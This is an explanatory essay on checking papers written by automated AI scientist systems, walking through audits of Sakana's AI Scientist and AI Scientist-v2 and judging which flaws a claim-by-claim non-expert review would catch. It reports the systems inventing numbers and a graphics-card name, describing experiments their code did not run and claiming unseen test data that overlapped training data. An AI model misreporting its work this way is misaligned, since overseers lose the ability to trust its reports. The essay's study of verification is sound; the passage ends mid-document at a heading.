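# Flaws found in papers produced by automated AI scientist systems, and which of them a claim-by-claim review by non-experts would catch

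## What AI scientist systems produce and how a claim-by-claim review works

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to propose a research idea, run experiments to test it and write up the results as a paper, with little or no human help. Most of these systems do machine learning research, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Automated research is older than language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Adam, a robot that generated and tested hypotheses about yeast genetics between 2004 and 2009. The current systems date from August 2024, when Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist and put the cost of a finished paper at about $15. The AI Scientist-v2, Agent Laboratory, AI-Researcher and DeepScientist followed in 2025, and AutoResearchClaw and Google's ScientistOne in 2026.

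AI scientist systems produce papers that look like ordinary conference papers, with an abstract, tables and a bibliography. Researchers who read them closely, often alongside the code and logs, found buggy experiments, made-up numbers, conclusions that went beyond the results and "new" ideas that had already been published. Those researchers were experts, and it's unclear which of these flaws non-experts would also find. A claim-by-claim review would split each paper into small statements and give them, one at a time, to careful people who have never done research in the field.

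### The stages of an AI scientist system

Some machine learning terms come up at every stage. A model learns from training data. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set, which is data they held back from training and tuning and should use only once, for the final result. Tuning means trying out settings, such as how long to train, and it requires separate data. Researchers compare a new method with a baseline, meaning the existing method, to show that the new one is an improvement. In an ablation, they remove one part of the new method and rerun the experiment to find out which parts produce the improvement.

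*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which first builds an archive of ideas within a subfield that the user picks. Each entry has a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan for the experiments. The system then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that look too much like published work. The plan is useful to a checker because it shows what the system set out to do before it had any results. The record of the search is also useful, if anybody kept it.

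The system then writes the code, either starting from a program people supply that reproduces a known training run or working from scratch. When it works from scratch, it goes through a preliminary investigation, a round of tuning, the main experiments and finally the ablations. At each step it tries several variants of the code in a tree search, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next step. This search produces many more scores than a short paper has room for, so the system has to select some of them, and how it does so matters a great deal.

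This stage leaves the most artifacts, meaning whatever the research produces besides the paper. They include the code, the result files, the plots, the logs of each run and the lab-journal-style notes that the system writes after every experiment. Sakana AI said it stored every file that its first system executed because the system sometimes made serious mistakes when writing up results and had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

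The AI Scientist writes its paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. It searches Semantic Scholar again, over 20 rounds, for papers to cite and writes a short justification for each candidate. Because the text is based on the notes, a mistake in them can carry over into the manuscript without looking like a mistake. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) observes that research pipelines in general can produce a paper that seems coherent because the same error appears in every section.

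Last, a language model reviews the paper. It writes five reviews, combines them and recommends acceptance or rejection. A checker shouldn't lean on this verdict. When Lu and colleagues tried their automated reviewer on real conference submissions, it recommended accepting 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 52% for submissions from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%. (The automated reviewer made up for it by turning away fewer good papers, so its overall accuracy came out close to the human level.)

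This material helps only if the system's makers release it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 20 release code and only nine report any method for checking that an idea is new. The novelty count is rough, because one person labelled the systems and a second, working from abstracts, agreed on just 60% of the novelty labels in a sample of ten. Only nine systems release the random seeds or run traces needed to reproduce a result, so a checker will often have the code without a record of what happened when it ran. Sometimes the checker will have only the manuscript and must do a paper-only review.

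### Why hand the checking to non-experts

Researchers in the same field are the natural people to check a paper, but they are short of time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people to cope. Most reviewers are early-career researchers who work unpaid. The ICML conference had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in the same year, according to Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Hiemstra (2026), an academic writing on social media, puts submissions to ICLR 2027, another large machine-learning conference, at 60,000 and relays a count that places this above the total for all earlier years.

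Those numbers cover all submissions, whether people or machines wrote them. Nobody seems to have a good count of the machine-written ones, and there are only a few figures from individual producers. A Chinese-language column, Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 short papers on AI in 228 hours and later another 166 in 17 days, at a little over a thousand dollars each. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts together. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, note that only about 42% of their main results came with a version that a computer could check.

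Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, attributes the problem to a change in how much effort it takes to write a paper compared with checking one. A plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which kept out a good deal of bad work. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce, but checking one takes nearly as much effort as before, and every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat it. Much of that effort goes into reconstructing from the prose how the claims rest on evidence and on other claims, a structure the author had (or should have had) in mind. If someone reconstructed it once and wrote down the pieces, other people could check them separately.

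Mathematicians already do something similar. They break a long proof into a graph of small lemmas, and volunteers translate these one by one into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Ma's example is the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, where some of the contributors were not experts. Lean accepts or rejects each lemma, so a weak contributor can't let an error through. But in an empirical paper the checker has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and no program verifies that judgement.

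Software is a serious alternative to human checkers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The best argument for keeping people involved is probably their independence. As Eigner and colleagues point out, two AI systems can agree because they misread a claim in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that either read it correctly.

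### How the review works

In a claim-by-claim review, also called decomposed review, someone splits a paper into small statements and checkers compare each statement with its evidence. The non-expert checkers considered here can read a table, search for a paper and follow Python code with comments, but they have done no research in the field.

A claim-by-claim review starts by splitting the paper into claims. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully worked-out procedure for this, although it also uses software to check the claims. A language model reads the whole paper and lists every explicit claim that someone could verify on its own. It splits a sentence into two claims if the halves need different evidence, or if one half could be true and the other false. It also records the passage each claim came from. Sixty papers yielded 7,300 claims, or about 120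 per paper. People could do this step by hand, but in the same study, graduate students with reviewing experience found 68% of the claims in a paper on average, compared with 88% for the software.

Eigner and colleagues also recommend freezing the list of claims before anyone starts checking, because a claim that proves hard to verify can otherwise turn into an easier one unnoticed.

The checker then gets one claim, the passage around it and the relevant evidence, which might be a table from the paper, the text of a cited work, commented code or the log of a run. The checker decides only whether this evidence supports the claim as written. FactReview allows four answers (supported, flawed, questioned, unverified), but non-experts could probably manage with three (supported, contradicted, can't tell).

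What evidence a claim needs depends on what sort of claim it is. Meng and colleagues distinguish four types, which they use in an audit of machine-written papers:

- A citation claim is about what a source found, as in "Smith et al. showed X". The source has to exist, and its content has to fit the description.
- A numerical claim reports a figure, such as an accuracy of 87.3% on some task. The figure has to match a recorded output, for instance a line in a log.
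- A method claim is about what the researchers did, as in "we use a 3-layer MLP" (a small neural network). The code has to do the same thing.
- A conclusion claim is about what follows, as in "outperforms baseline by 5%". It has to follow from other claims that have themselves held up.

Meng and colleagues don't present the list as complete. For example, it leaves out theoretical properties and qualitative observations because checking those takes expertise or subjective judgement.

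The last step is to combine the answers. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a paper with 119 sound claims and one false headline result would score 99%. When several verdicts apply to one claim, Eigner and colleagues give the claim the worst one. The same rule makes sense for a whole paper, at least for the claims that carry its main result. One central claim that is contradicted, or that nobody could settle, is enough to send the paper to an expert. Fixing the rule in advance also helps. Yue and colleagues normally have a simple program assign each claim's status from the collected evidence. When a language model did this instead, the share of flawed or doubtful claims that passed as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

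Splitting an argument well, however, takes expert judgement. Ma concedes that a bad split can hide the real difficulty of an argument inside one large, opaque piece. Some arguments are also hard to split because their premises support the conclusion only jointly, and a checker who sees one premise at a time can't tell whether the premises are enough together. By the sensible test in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splitting is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if some pieces still call for judgement.

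### An invented example

Take this abstract, which is made up, as are the method and the paper it cites:

> Text classifiers do badly on topics with few examples. Rivera and Holm (2021) showed that blending pairs of training images improves image classifiers. We introduce PairBlend, which blends pairs of news articles from different topics during training. PairBlend reaches 84.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 81.6% for the same classifier without blending. When we pair articles from the same topic instead, the improvement disappears, so the gain comes from mixing topics. PairBlend makes text classifiers more reliable on rare topics.

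A splitter might get five claims out of it.

| Claim | Type | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and Holm (2021) showed that blending pairs of training images improves image classifiers. | Citation | The cited paper: whether it exists, and whether its results fit this description |
| PairBlend blends pairs of articles from different topics during training. | Method | The part of the training code that picks the pairs |
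| PairBlend reaches 84.1% on the test set, against 81.6% without blending. | Numerical | The results table, then the result files and logs of both runs |
| The gain comes from crossing topics. | Conclusion | The ablation: its scores, and the code that produced them |
| PairBlend makes text classifiers more reliable on rare topics. | Conclusion | Accuracy on the test set, topic by topic |

Even this list depends on the splitter's choices. Under the FactReview rule, the numerical claim should be two claims, because each number has its own log. The list also leaves out the abstract's opening sentence because it reads like background, but that sentence could be wrong too.

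The claim about rare topics shows how splitting an abstract into separate claims can help a non-expert find missing evidence. In the abstract, the claim sounds like a summary of what came before. On its own, next to a table that has only overall accuracy, it looks unsupported, because the whole improvement could have come from common topics. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about text classifiers.

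### Four verdicts

For any given flaw, a review of this kind can turn out in one of four ways, and PairBlend can illustrate each of them.

The flaw may be *caught from the paper alone*. Suppose the abstract has 84.1% and the results table has 82.4%. A checker with both in front of them needs nothing else. Real cases can be cruder than that. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found submissions to ICLR 2027 with notes in them stating that the values in their tables were placeholders, to be replaced with real measurements. (Shah is careful to add that this doesn't establish whether AI had a hand in them.)

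A flaw may also be *caught with artifacts or a literature search*. For example, the abstract and the table both give 84.1%, but the log of the final run gives 81.9%. A reviewer couldn't find this mismatch by rereading the manuscript. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, work through a similar case, in which an agent reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The same verdict covers a cited paper that doesn't exist. It also covers the case where someone else published PairBlend three years earlier under another name, if a search with ordinary words finds the earlier paper.

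Some flaws are *caught only with expert knowledge*. Suppose every number matches its log, but the classifier without blending is a poor baseline, and people in the field know of a standard method that reaches 88%. A non-expert would confirm that 84.1 is more than 81.6 but miss the poor baseline. Sakana AI acknowledged in 2024 that its system could make unfair comparisons with baselines.

The last possibility is that the flaw is *missed because no claim states the flaw*. For example, the system might have trained eight versions of PairBlend, measured all eight on the test set and reported only the one that scored highest. This is post-hoc selection, which means choosing which result to report after seeing how each one did on the test set. The 84.1% matches a log, but it is probably too high, since the best of eight scores is partly due to luck. None of the five claims is false, but the paper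 leaves out the selection, so a checker who works down the list never gets a question about it. The evidence may be in the same folder as the log that the checker has just opened. One of the questions that Yin and colleagues want an audit to answer is "What was discarded?" That question is useful, but it concerns the whole run and doesn't come from any sentence in the paper.

These verdicts are judgements. The evaluators who examined AI scientist papers in 2025 and 2026 did not give single claims to non-experts, so nobody has counted how many of the known flaws such checkers would have found. A flaw counts as "caught" here if a reasonable split of the paper would have produced a claim that the flaw makes false or unsupported, and the checker would have had evidence of the flaw in a form they could read. A tired or careless checker might still accept the claim, and only experiments with human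 checkers can show how often that happens. The verdict also depends on what the makers of a system release. For example, the false 84.1% is easy to catch with the log but nearly impossible to catch without it.

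## The first AI Scientist tested on recommender systems

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), released as a preprint in February 2025, was the first thorough outside test of an AI scientist system. The evaluators ran the system themselves, using the version Sakana had released the year before, so they had the code and result files as well as the finished papers. They softened the preprint's subtitle, "Wishful Thinking or an Emerging Reality", to "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?" for the journal version in June.

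Sakana has since replaced the system, and the language model behind it, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is several generations old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The individual flaws are still worth examining because Beel and colleagues described a few of them precisely enough for us to work out who could have caught them.

### The set-up

The experiments were about recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from what that person and others have liked. All the experiments used MovieLens-100k, a collection of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films.

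Beel and colleagues wrote the 6,260-character starting program, or template. It uses matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusting them a little at a time to shrink the prediction error. The system's task was to make recommenders like this one use less energy. The evaluators supplied two seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation (explained below) and adaptive learning rates, which vary the size of the adjustments during training. The system added ten more.

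Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix, and it often cycled through broken versions of the same code. This fits Sakana's own figures. In the GPT-4o runs reported in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), only about half of the ideas that passed the novelty check got through the experiments. Bugs in code that runs matter more to a reviewer, because a crash leaves no paper to review.

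The other seven experiments each led to a manuscript of six to eight pages. The whole exercise cost $42 in fees to OpenAI, or $6 per manuscript.

### Faults in the seven manuscripts

Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, in both experimental settings and results. Four had structural faults, such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of a conclusion. The median manuscript had five references. Only five of the 34 references across all seven manuscripts dated from 2020 or later.

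A non-expert with the result files and the code would probably have caught most of the bad numbers. Beel and colleagues don't break the errors down further, so it's unclear how many a checker could have found in the manuscript alone. Lu and colleagues describe two errors in one of their own showcase papers, only one of which a checker could find that way. The system reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better, which anyone who knows the right direction can catch from the paper. The same manuscript named the wrong model of graphics card. The system had no information about the hardware it ran on and made up the name, so a checker would need a record of the hardware to notice.

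The placeholder "Conclusions Here" isn't a claim, so a splitter who lists only claims would never pass it on to a checker. But the splitter has to read the whole paper and would almost certainly notice it. The same goes for a section that appears twice. Both faults count as caught from the paper alone, though the splitter would be the one to catch them.

A claim-by-claim review is more likely to miss that the references are few and old. Each of the five may exist and fit its description, in which case every citation claim passes. The flaw is in what the system didn't cite, and no sentence in the paper is about that, so reviewers have no claim to check. Non-experts can count the references and check their dates, but someone has to ask them to.

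The AI Scientist's own reviewer, which Sakana AI had advertised as having near-human accuracy, recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It often complained that they used a single small dataset, which was the evaluators' choice, and it missed the repeated text, the missing sections and the faulty results. Its rejections are weak evidence that the manuscripts were bad, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers that Beel and colleagues gave it. A conference had accepted five of those ten, and the only one the AI reviewer accepted was one that human reviewers had rejected. Lu and colleagues had also found it too harsh. When GPT-4o decided whether to accept or reject papers, it rejected 76% of those that a conference had accepted. It came close to human reviewers only after Lu and colleagues ignored its decisions and applied a cut-off to its scores.

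So the reviewer reached the right decision on seven bad papers without finding their serious flaws. A claim-by-claim review would be less likely to be right by accident, because a checker has to point to a particular claim and the evidence against it.

### Novelty by keyword search

To decide whether an idea is new, the first AI Scientist has the language model search Semantic Scholar. The model writes a query, gets up to ten results with their abstracts, and can repeat this for up to ten rounds. If it finds no paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, the idea counts as novel. In the prompt, which they print in full, Lu and colleagues advise the model that a query works best if it can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors, but this is not much help in finding work the model doesn't know about.

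The novelty check passed all twelve ideas in the test, including adaptive learning rates and micro-batching (updating the model after a small group of examples), which are both standard techniques. It had flagged some ideas in earlier trials. But the check was also lenient in Sakana's own tests, where GPT-4o judged 80%, 85% and 100% of its own ideas to be novel across the three research topics that Lu and colleagues tried.

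The clearest failure of the novelty check was on e-fold cross-validation. *E-fold Cross-validation* (Beel, Wegmeth and Vente, 2024) had proposed the method under that name in April 2024, and two papers testing it followed within the year. The AI Scientist's manuscript cited none of this work, although Semantic Scholar had papers with that exact term. Beel and colleagues attribute the poor novelty checks to keyword matching, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a keyword search for the exact phrase would have found the papers. Either the system searched for something else or it misjudged the results.

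A non-expert who typed the phrase into a search engine would have found the answer in a minute, so this flaw is *caught with a literature search*. Micro-batching is slightly harder to check because the usual term is mini-batching, but a search in ordinary words would probably find it. Known techniques applied in a new setting are difficult to judge, such as pruning (removing the less useful parts of a model) applied to matrix factorisation. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these ideas may have been new within recommender systems, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether that is enough for a paper. Later studies have measured the reuse of published ideas more systematically.

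### The e-fold experiment, step by step

Cross-validation measures how good a model is. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into k equal parts, or folds. They train the model k times, each time leaving out a different fold and testing on it, and average the k scores. With the common choice of ten folds, this takes about ten times as much computing as training and testing once.

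E-fold cross-validation stops early, once the scores have stabilized. Mahlich, Vente and Beel (2024), in *From Theory to Practice*, measure the spread of the scores after each fold. They stop when the spread has shrunk or stayed about the same twice in a row, which happened after 5.67 folds on average. Baumgart, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024), in *e-Fold Cross-Validation for Recommender-System Evaluation*, used a different stopping rule and stopped after 4.15 folds on average. Their scores differed from the ten-fold scores by 1.81%. Both papers treat the ten-fold score as the truth and test how closely it can be matched using less energy.

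The AI Scientist planned to try e values of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then presented e-fold as better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues found several flaws in this, some of which a non-expert would find more easily than others.

**The paper describes a test of several values.** A splitter would turn this into a method claim. A checker with only the manuscript would have little reason to doubt it unless the results for some of the values were visibly missing. A checker with the result files can look for a separate result for each value, so this is *caught with artifacts*. But if the system labelled its runs with the values it meant to use, the files would appear correct, and the checker would have to read the code.

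**The code kept e at 2.** This is also *caught with artifacts*, and the code is unusually easy to read because the system added only 818 characters, or about 30 lines, to the template for this experiment. A checker who has both versions can read just the added lines, find where e gets its value and see whether anything changes it. The code's length didn't change in the four later rounds of editing, but the checker should compare the files themselves, because swapping a 2 for a 3 leaves the length the same. Non-experts might still get lost if the value passes through several functions before the program uses it. Lu and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that a wrong implementation can be hard to catch and that people should check the code by hand before trusting the results.

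**The system didn't re-run the baseline.** It compared its new e-fold scores with existing k-fold results. This was partly the fault of the system's makers. In the standard prompt for the experiment stage, they tell the model that it already has the baseline results and doesn't need to re-run them. That saves time and does no harm as long as the new experiment measures success in the same way as the old one, but this experiment changed the measure. Lu and colleagues admit to a similar problem, in which the system changes a metric and then ignores the change when it compares the result with the baseline.

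A non-expert would most likely accept the baseline figure because it matches a file. Unless the manuscript states that the system ran both methods afresh, nothing in it is false, and the flaw is *missed because no claim states the flaw*. A standing rule that both numbers in a comparison must come from the same set of runs would reveal the flaw, but someone who knows why this matters would have to supply the rule.

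**The reported advantage is impossible by design.** According to Beel and colleagues, e-fold can save energy but can't perform better than k-fold. A single e-fold score can come out higher than the ten-fold score if the folds tested before stopping happen to be easy ones, but this is a measurement error rather than a real improvement. Mahlich and colleagues show a run with the opposite error, where the early score was clearly too low.

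The results table does not show this, so a non-expert would see that the e-fold score is better and mark the conclusion as supported. The flaw is therefore *caught only with expert knowledge*, although this is borderline, because the explanation in Mahlich and colleagues is clear enough that a careful reader might object after reading it. In a claim-by-claim review, however, the person reading that paper would be checking whether the idea is new, and someone else, with only the table, would be judging the comparison.

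With the code, the review would still have stopped this manuscript. The claim about several values of e is false and central to the experiment, so the reviewers would have sent the paper to an expert, who could then have found the baseline problem and the impossible result. Without the code, the outcome would have depended on the novelty search, which would have shown that the idea was old but not that the experiment was broken.

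### One second in 116

In another manuscript, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds and a slightly smaller prediction error, but memory use increased.

The small size of the saving is *caught from the paper alone*, at least if the checker gets the right claim. If the splitter writes "the new method trains faster", the checker will compare 115 with 116 and mark the claim as supported. If the splitter keeps the system's actual conclusion, that the method is energy-efficient, the checker will probably find that a saving of less than 1% is weak support for it.

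The difference in running time may also be due to chance. The same program on the same computer rarely takes the same time twice, and the manuscripts had no confidence intervals, which would have shown how much the figures vary by chance. A checker doesn't need statistics to ask how many times the system ran each version. The answer isn't in the manuscript, so the right verdict is "can't tell", which would send the paper to an expert. I expect some non-experts would ask this question, but many would be satisfied with the two numbers.

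The higher memory use is easier to miss. Yue and colleagues' splitting rule puts time and memory in separate claims, and both would pass, since the time did fall and the memory use did rise. A checker would notice that the higher memory use conflicts with the claim about energy efficiency only if that claim came with the whole results table, in which case the flaw is *caught from the paper alone*.

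Beel and colleagues also found it suspicious that a method meant to save energy made better predictions. They would expect the opposite, and the manuscript didn't discuss it. This is *caught only with expert knowledge*, if it is a flaw at all. Less training can improve predictions when a model has started to memorise its training data, so an expert would have to check the details.

Training time isn't energy, but researchers often use indirect measures like this. Baumgart and colleagues calculate their own figure, 41.5% of the energy, by counting folds (4.15 out of ten). A non-expert who rejected every indirect measure would wrongly flag many ordinary papers written by humans.

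### The student who ran the system

Baumgart, who set up and ran the system, was a third-year bachelor's student with basic knowledge of machine learning. Installing it took about five hours and writing the template another 15. The team spent ten more on seed ideas, reviewing the outputs and refining the results. So someone without a research career can get a system like this running and access the code and logs needed to check its claims.

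A non-expert might not have found these flaws. Beel and colleagues don't record who found which flaw, and the student wasn't working alone. *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a note from WING, the research group in Singapore that took part, describes him as a talented undergraduate who worked as a research assistant in coordination with an adviser there. He was also the first author of the paper that tested e-fold cross-validation on recommender systems, and Beel had helped to invent the method. That made them especially well placed to see that the reported advantage made no sense, and they might have overlooked a similar mistake in a method they knew less well.

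### A replication by another student

Papoyan repeated the test in *AI Scientist in Practice*, as a student at the University of Siegen, for a practical course that Beel co-taught. He used the same dataset, the same model (GPT-4o) and a template for the same kind of recommender, and got much the same results.

| | Beel and colleagues | Papoyan |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that failed | 5 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
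| Ideas labelled novel | 12 of 12, several of them well known | 4 of 5, all of them known |
| Manuscripts | 7 | 5 |
| Median number of references | 5 | 4 |
| Cost per manuscript | $6 | about €9 |

Papoyan judged how novel the ideas were from his general knowledge of machine learning, without a systematic search. This suggests that people can spot the crudest novelty failures without being specialists, although he knows more than a non-expert checker would.

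His reading of the five manuscripts is perhaps more interesting, because it's a rare record of what a student notices in such papers. He found file names printed where plots should have been, and an irrelevant reference to the Transformer, a design for language models. He also noted that the system didn't justify its settings and never tested whether its improvements were more than chance. Unlike Beel and colleagues, he doesn't report any invented results, though he compared the numbers in the abstracts with those in the tables. There may have been none, but that comparison would miss a number that the system invented and used consistently. A reader could catch such a number only by checking the result files.

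Papoyan also largely accepted the headline results. He reports that one manuscript's rule for stopping training early significantly reduced time and energy use and improved accuracy, the same combination that made Beel and colleagues suspicious. The result may be correct, for the reason given above, but the runs weren't repeated. Papoyan lists the missing statistical tests among the paper's weaknesses but doesn't qualify his account of the result. A claim-by-claim review might help, since the checker would have to decide whether the evidence supports that claim. One student's reading of five papers can't settle whether it would, especially as nobody has published a second audit of the same manuscripts.

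Both studies are limited mainly by their use of one small dataset, one research topic and one template. Beel and colleagues note that their fixed seed ideas may also have affected the results. Four of the seven manuscripts had bad numbers, but with so few manuscripts, it could easily have been two or six. The replication makes it less likely that the failed experiments and poor novelty checks were a fluke, but it came from the same university and kept nearly everything else the same. We can't tell from either study how often the AI Scientist would have made these mistakes in another field.

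## The AI Scientist-v2 paper that passed workshop review

Sakana AI's second system, The AI Scientist-v2, works without a starting program. In early 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one scored high enough to get in. The developers also reviewed all three papers themselves and read the code. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) printed the papers with their notes in the margins, so we can compare what the peer reviewers noticed with what a closer reading found.

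The people who built the system and chose the papers also did this audit, and no outsider checked their findings. They openly reported many faults, but they had an interest in the paper looking good.

### The submission

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, is for negative results and other disappointments in deep learning. Three of its 43 submissions were the system's papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

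One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand, because researchers hadn't yet settled whether to publish AI-generated work. It therefore never went through the meta-review, in which the organisers make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it.

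The developers also picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system produced. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. They don't say how many manuscripts they discarded, so we can't calculate a success rate. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called the result "a bit misleading" in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* because of this selection.

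### What the Nature paper changed

The technical report announced the first entirely AI-generated paper to be accepted by peer review, but Lu and colleagues were more careful in their March 2026 Nature article, where they call the paper "an example" that passed "the first round of peer review". Sakana AI still called it the first in its announcement of the Nature article. Lu and colleagues add that, according to the organisers, the workshop would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

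"The AI Scientist-v2: Workshop-Level Automated Scientific Discovery via Agentic Tree Search" reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. It acknowledges that the system can't yet meet the standard of a leading conference, or even reach workshop level consistently. It lists naive ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

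The AI Scientist-v2 team chose the three papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea. That check missed several of the faults below.

### The accepted paper's idea and result

The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 can also work out 7+4, but neural networks often do poorly on combinations that weren't in their training data. The system tested a possible remedy on a small network that reads an arithmetic expression one symbol at a time and outputs the answer.

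The network was an LSTM, a design that keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. Training adjusts a network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is normally just its error on the task. The system added a penalty for large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × average squared change between successive hidden states

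The weight λ sets the penalty's strength. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. The system's reasoning was that smaller changes would make the network more likely to build its answer from the parts of the expression.

The penalty didn't improve accuracy. Without it, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, made the penalised changes smaller but sometimes lowered accuracy. Expressions with more operators were harder for the network with or without the penalty.

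### Test expressions from the training data

The system wrote that it used 1,000 training expressions and a test set of "200 expressions not seen during training". But its code generated each expression by picking two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, without keeping training expressions out of the test set. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, and found that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

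The true overlap is probably higher than 57%. There are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 such expressions, and the chance that 1,000 random draws miss any given one is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression should also be in the training set. The 57% may come from counting each shared expression only once, since 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200. Even with all four operators, about 95% of the test expressions would be in the training set.

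If so, the experiment provides almost no evidence about unseen combinations, the subject of the paper. The developers wrote that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results, but they still considered the paper technically sound.

This flaw is *caught with artifacts*. The false claim is explicit, so any reasonable splitter would list it, and a checker could look up a few test expressions in the training data. If nobody saved the data, the checker would have to run the code or notice that it never removes duplicates. With only the manuscript, a checker might wonder how there can be 1,000 different sums of two digits, but the manuscript doesn't say how long the expressions are, so the right answer would be "can't tell".

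### The penalty on the wrong layer

The network turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the LSTM reads it. The paper describes a penalty on the hidden states, but the code applies it to the embeddings.

Yamada and colleagues call this unclear and potentially misleading, since embeddings are technically a hidden layer too. But it means that the experiment didn't test the remedy the paper describes. The embedding of 3 is the same in every expression, so the penalty only pulls the embeddings of different symbols closer together. It doesn't act directly on the running summary in which the network combines them.

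A non-expert could easily miss this even with the code open. The line `hidden_states = model.embedding(expr)` stores the embeddings under the name `hidden_states`, so someone looking for hidden states would probably mark the claim as supported. A careful checker with the whole network definition might see that the embeddings come before the LSTM, but would still need to know what researchers usually mean by "hidden state". This is a close call, but it's best classed as *caught only with expert knowledge*.

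### Figures and settings

The developers found that charts in five of the paper's nine figures conflicted with the text or captions. They also found settings that didn't match the code.

| What the system wrote | What the developers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adding attention, which lets the network draw on all the symbols at once, gives similar accuracy. | The chart shows 100% with attention, well above the ordinary LSTM. | Caught from the paper alone |
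| Test accuracy reaches about 84%. | The chart next to this caption only goes up to 40%. | Caught from the paper alone |
| Accuracy falls as expressions get more operators. | The chart shows loss, which rises. The meaning is roughly the same. | Caught from the paper alone |
| Larger embeddings don't consistently improve accuracy. | Accuracy improves and then levels off. | Caught from the paper alone |
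| A chart shows accuracy at different rates of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). | It shows only the best setting. | Caught from the paper alone |
| The harder expressions include nested ones. | The data had no nested expressions. | Caught with artifacts |
| The settings include a dropout rate of 0.2, penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a function called ReLU. | The dropout rate was 0.3, a weight of 0.01 took the place of the two listed, and the code didn't use ReLU. | Caught with artifacts |

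The mistake about attention is the most serious of these because the system concluded from it that attention doesn't solve the problem. A checker only has to compare the heights of two bars to catch it, but has to look at the figure itself because the caption repeats the error. The AI Scientist-v2 has a vision model that compares figures with their captions, but it did not catch this error.

Yamada and colleagues reran the attention experiment and again got 100% accuracy. When they replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and from 85% to 0% with the ordinary LSTM. They concluded that the original task had been too easy. This flaw is *caught only with expert knowledge*, because someone has to think of a harder version of the task and run it.

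### Citations

The system cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it. This fault got the most publicity but is one of the least important. Sakana AI called this kind of error embarrassing.

A claim-by-claim review would probably miss this flaw. The sentence's only claim is that the network is an LSTM, and the cited textbook does cover LSTMs. The original authors don't get credit, but checkers would miss this because no claim states it. If they were always told to look for the original source, one search would be enough to catch it.

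An easier citation to fault is a 2017 paper on meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly to new tasks), which the system listed among earlier efforts to improve compositional generalisation. The developers doubted that it belonged there. A checker who opened the paper would find that it is about something else, so this flaw is *caught with a literature search*.

### What the workshop reviewers noticed

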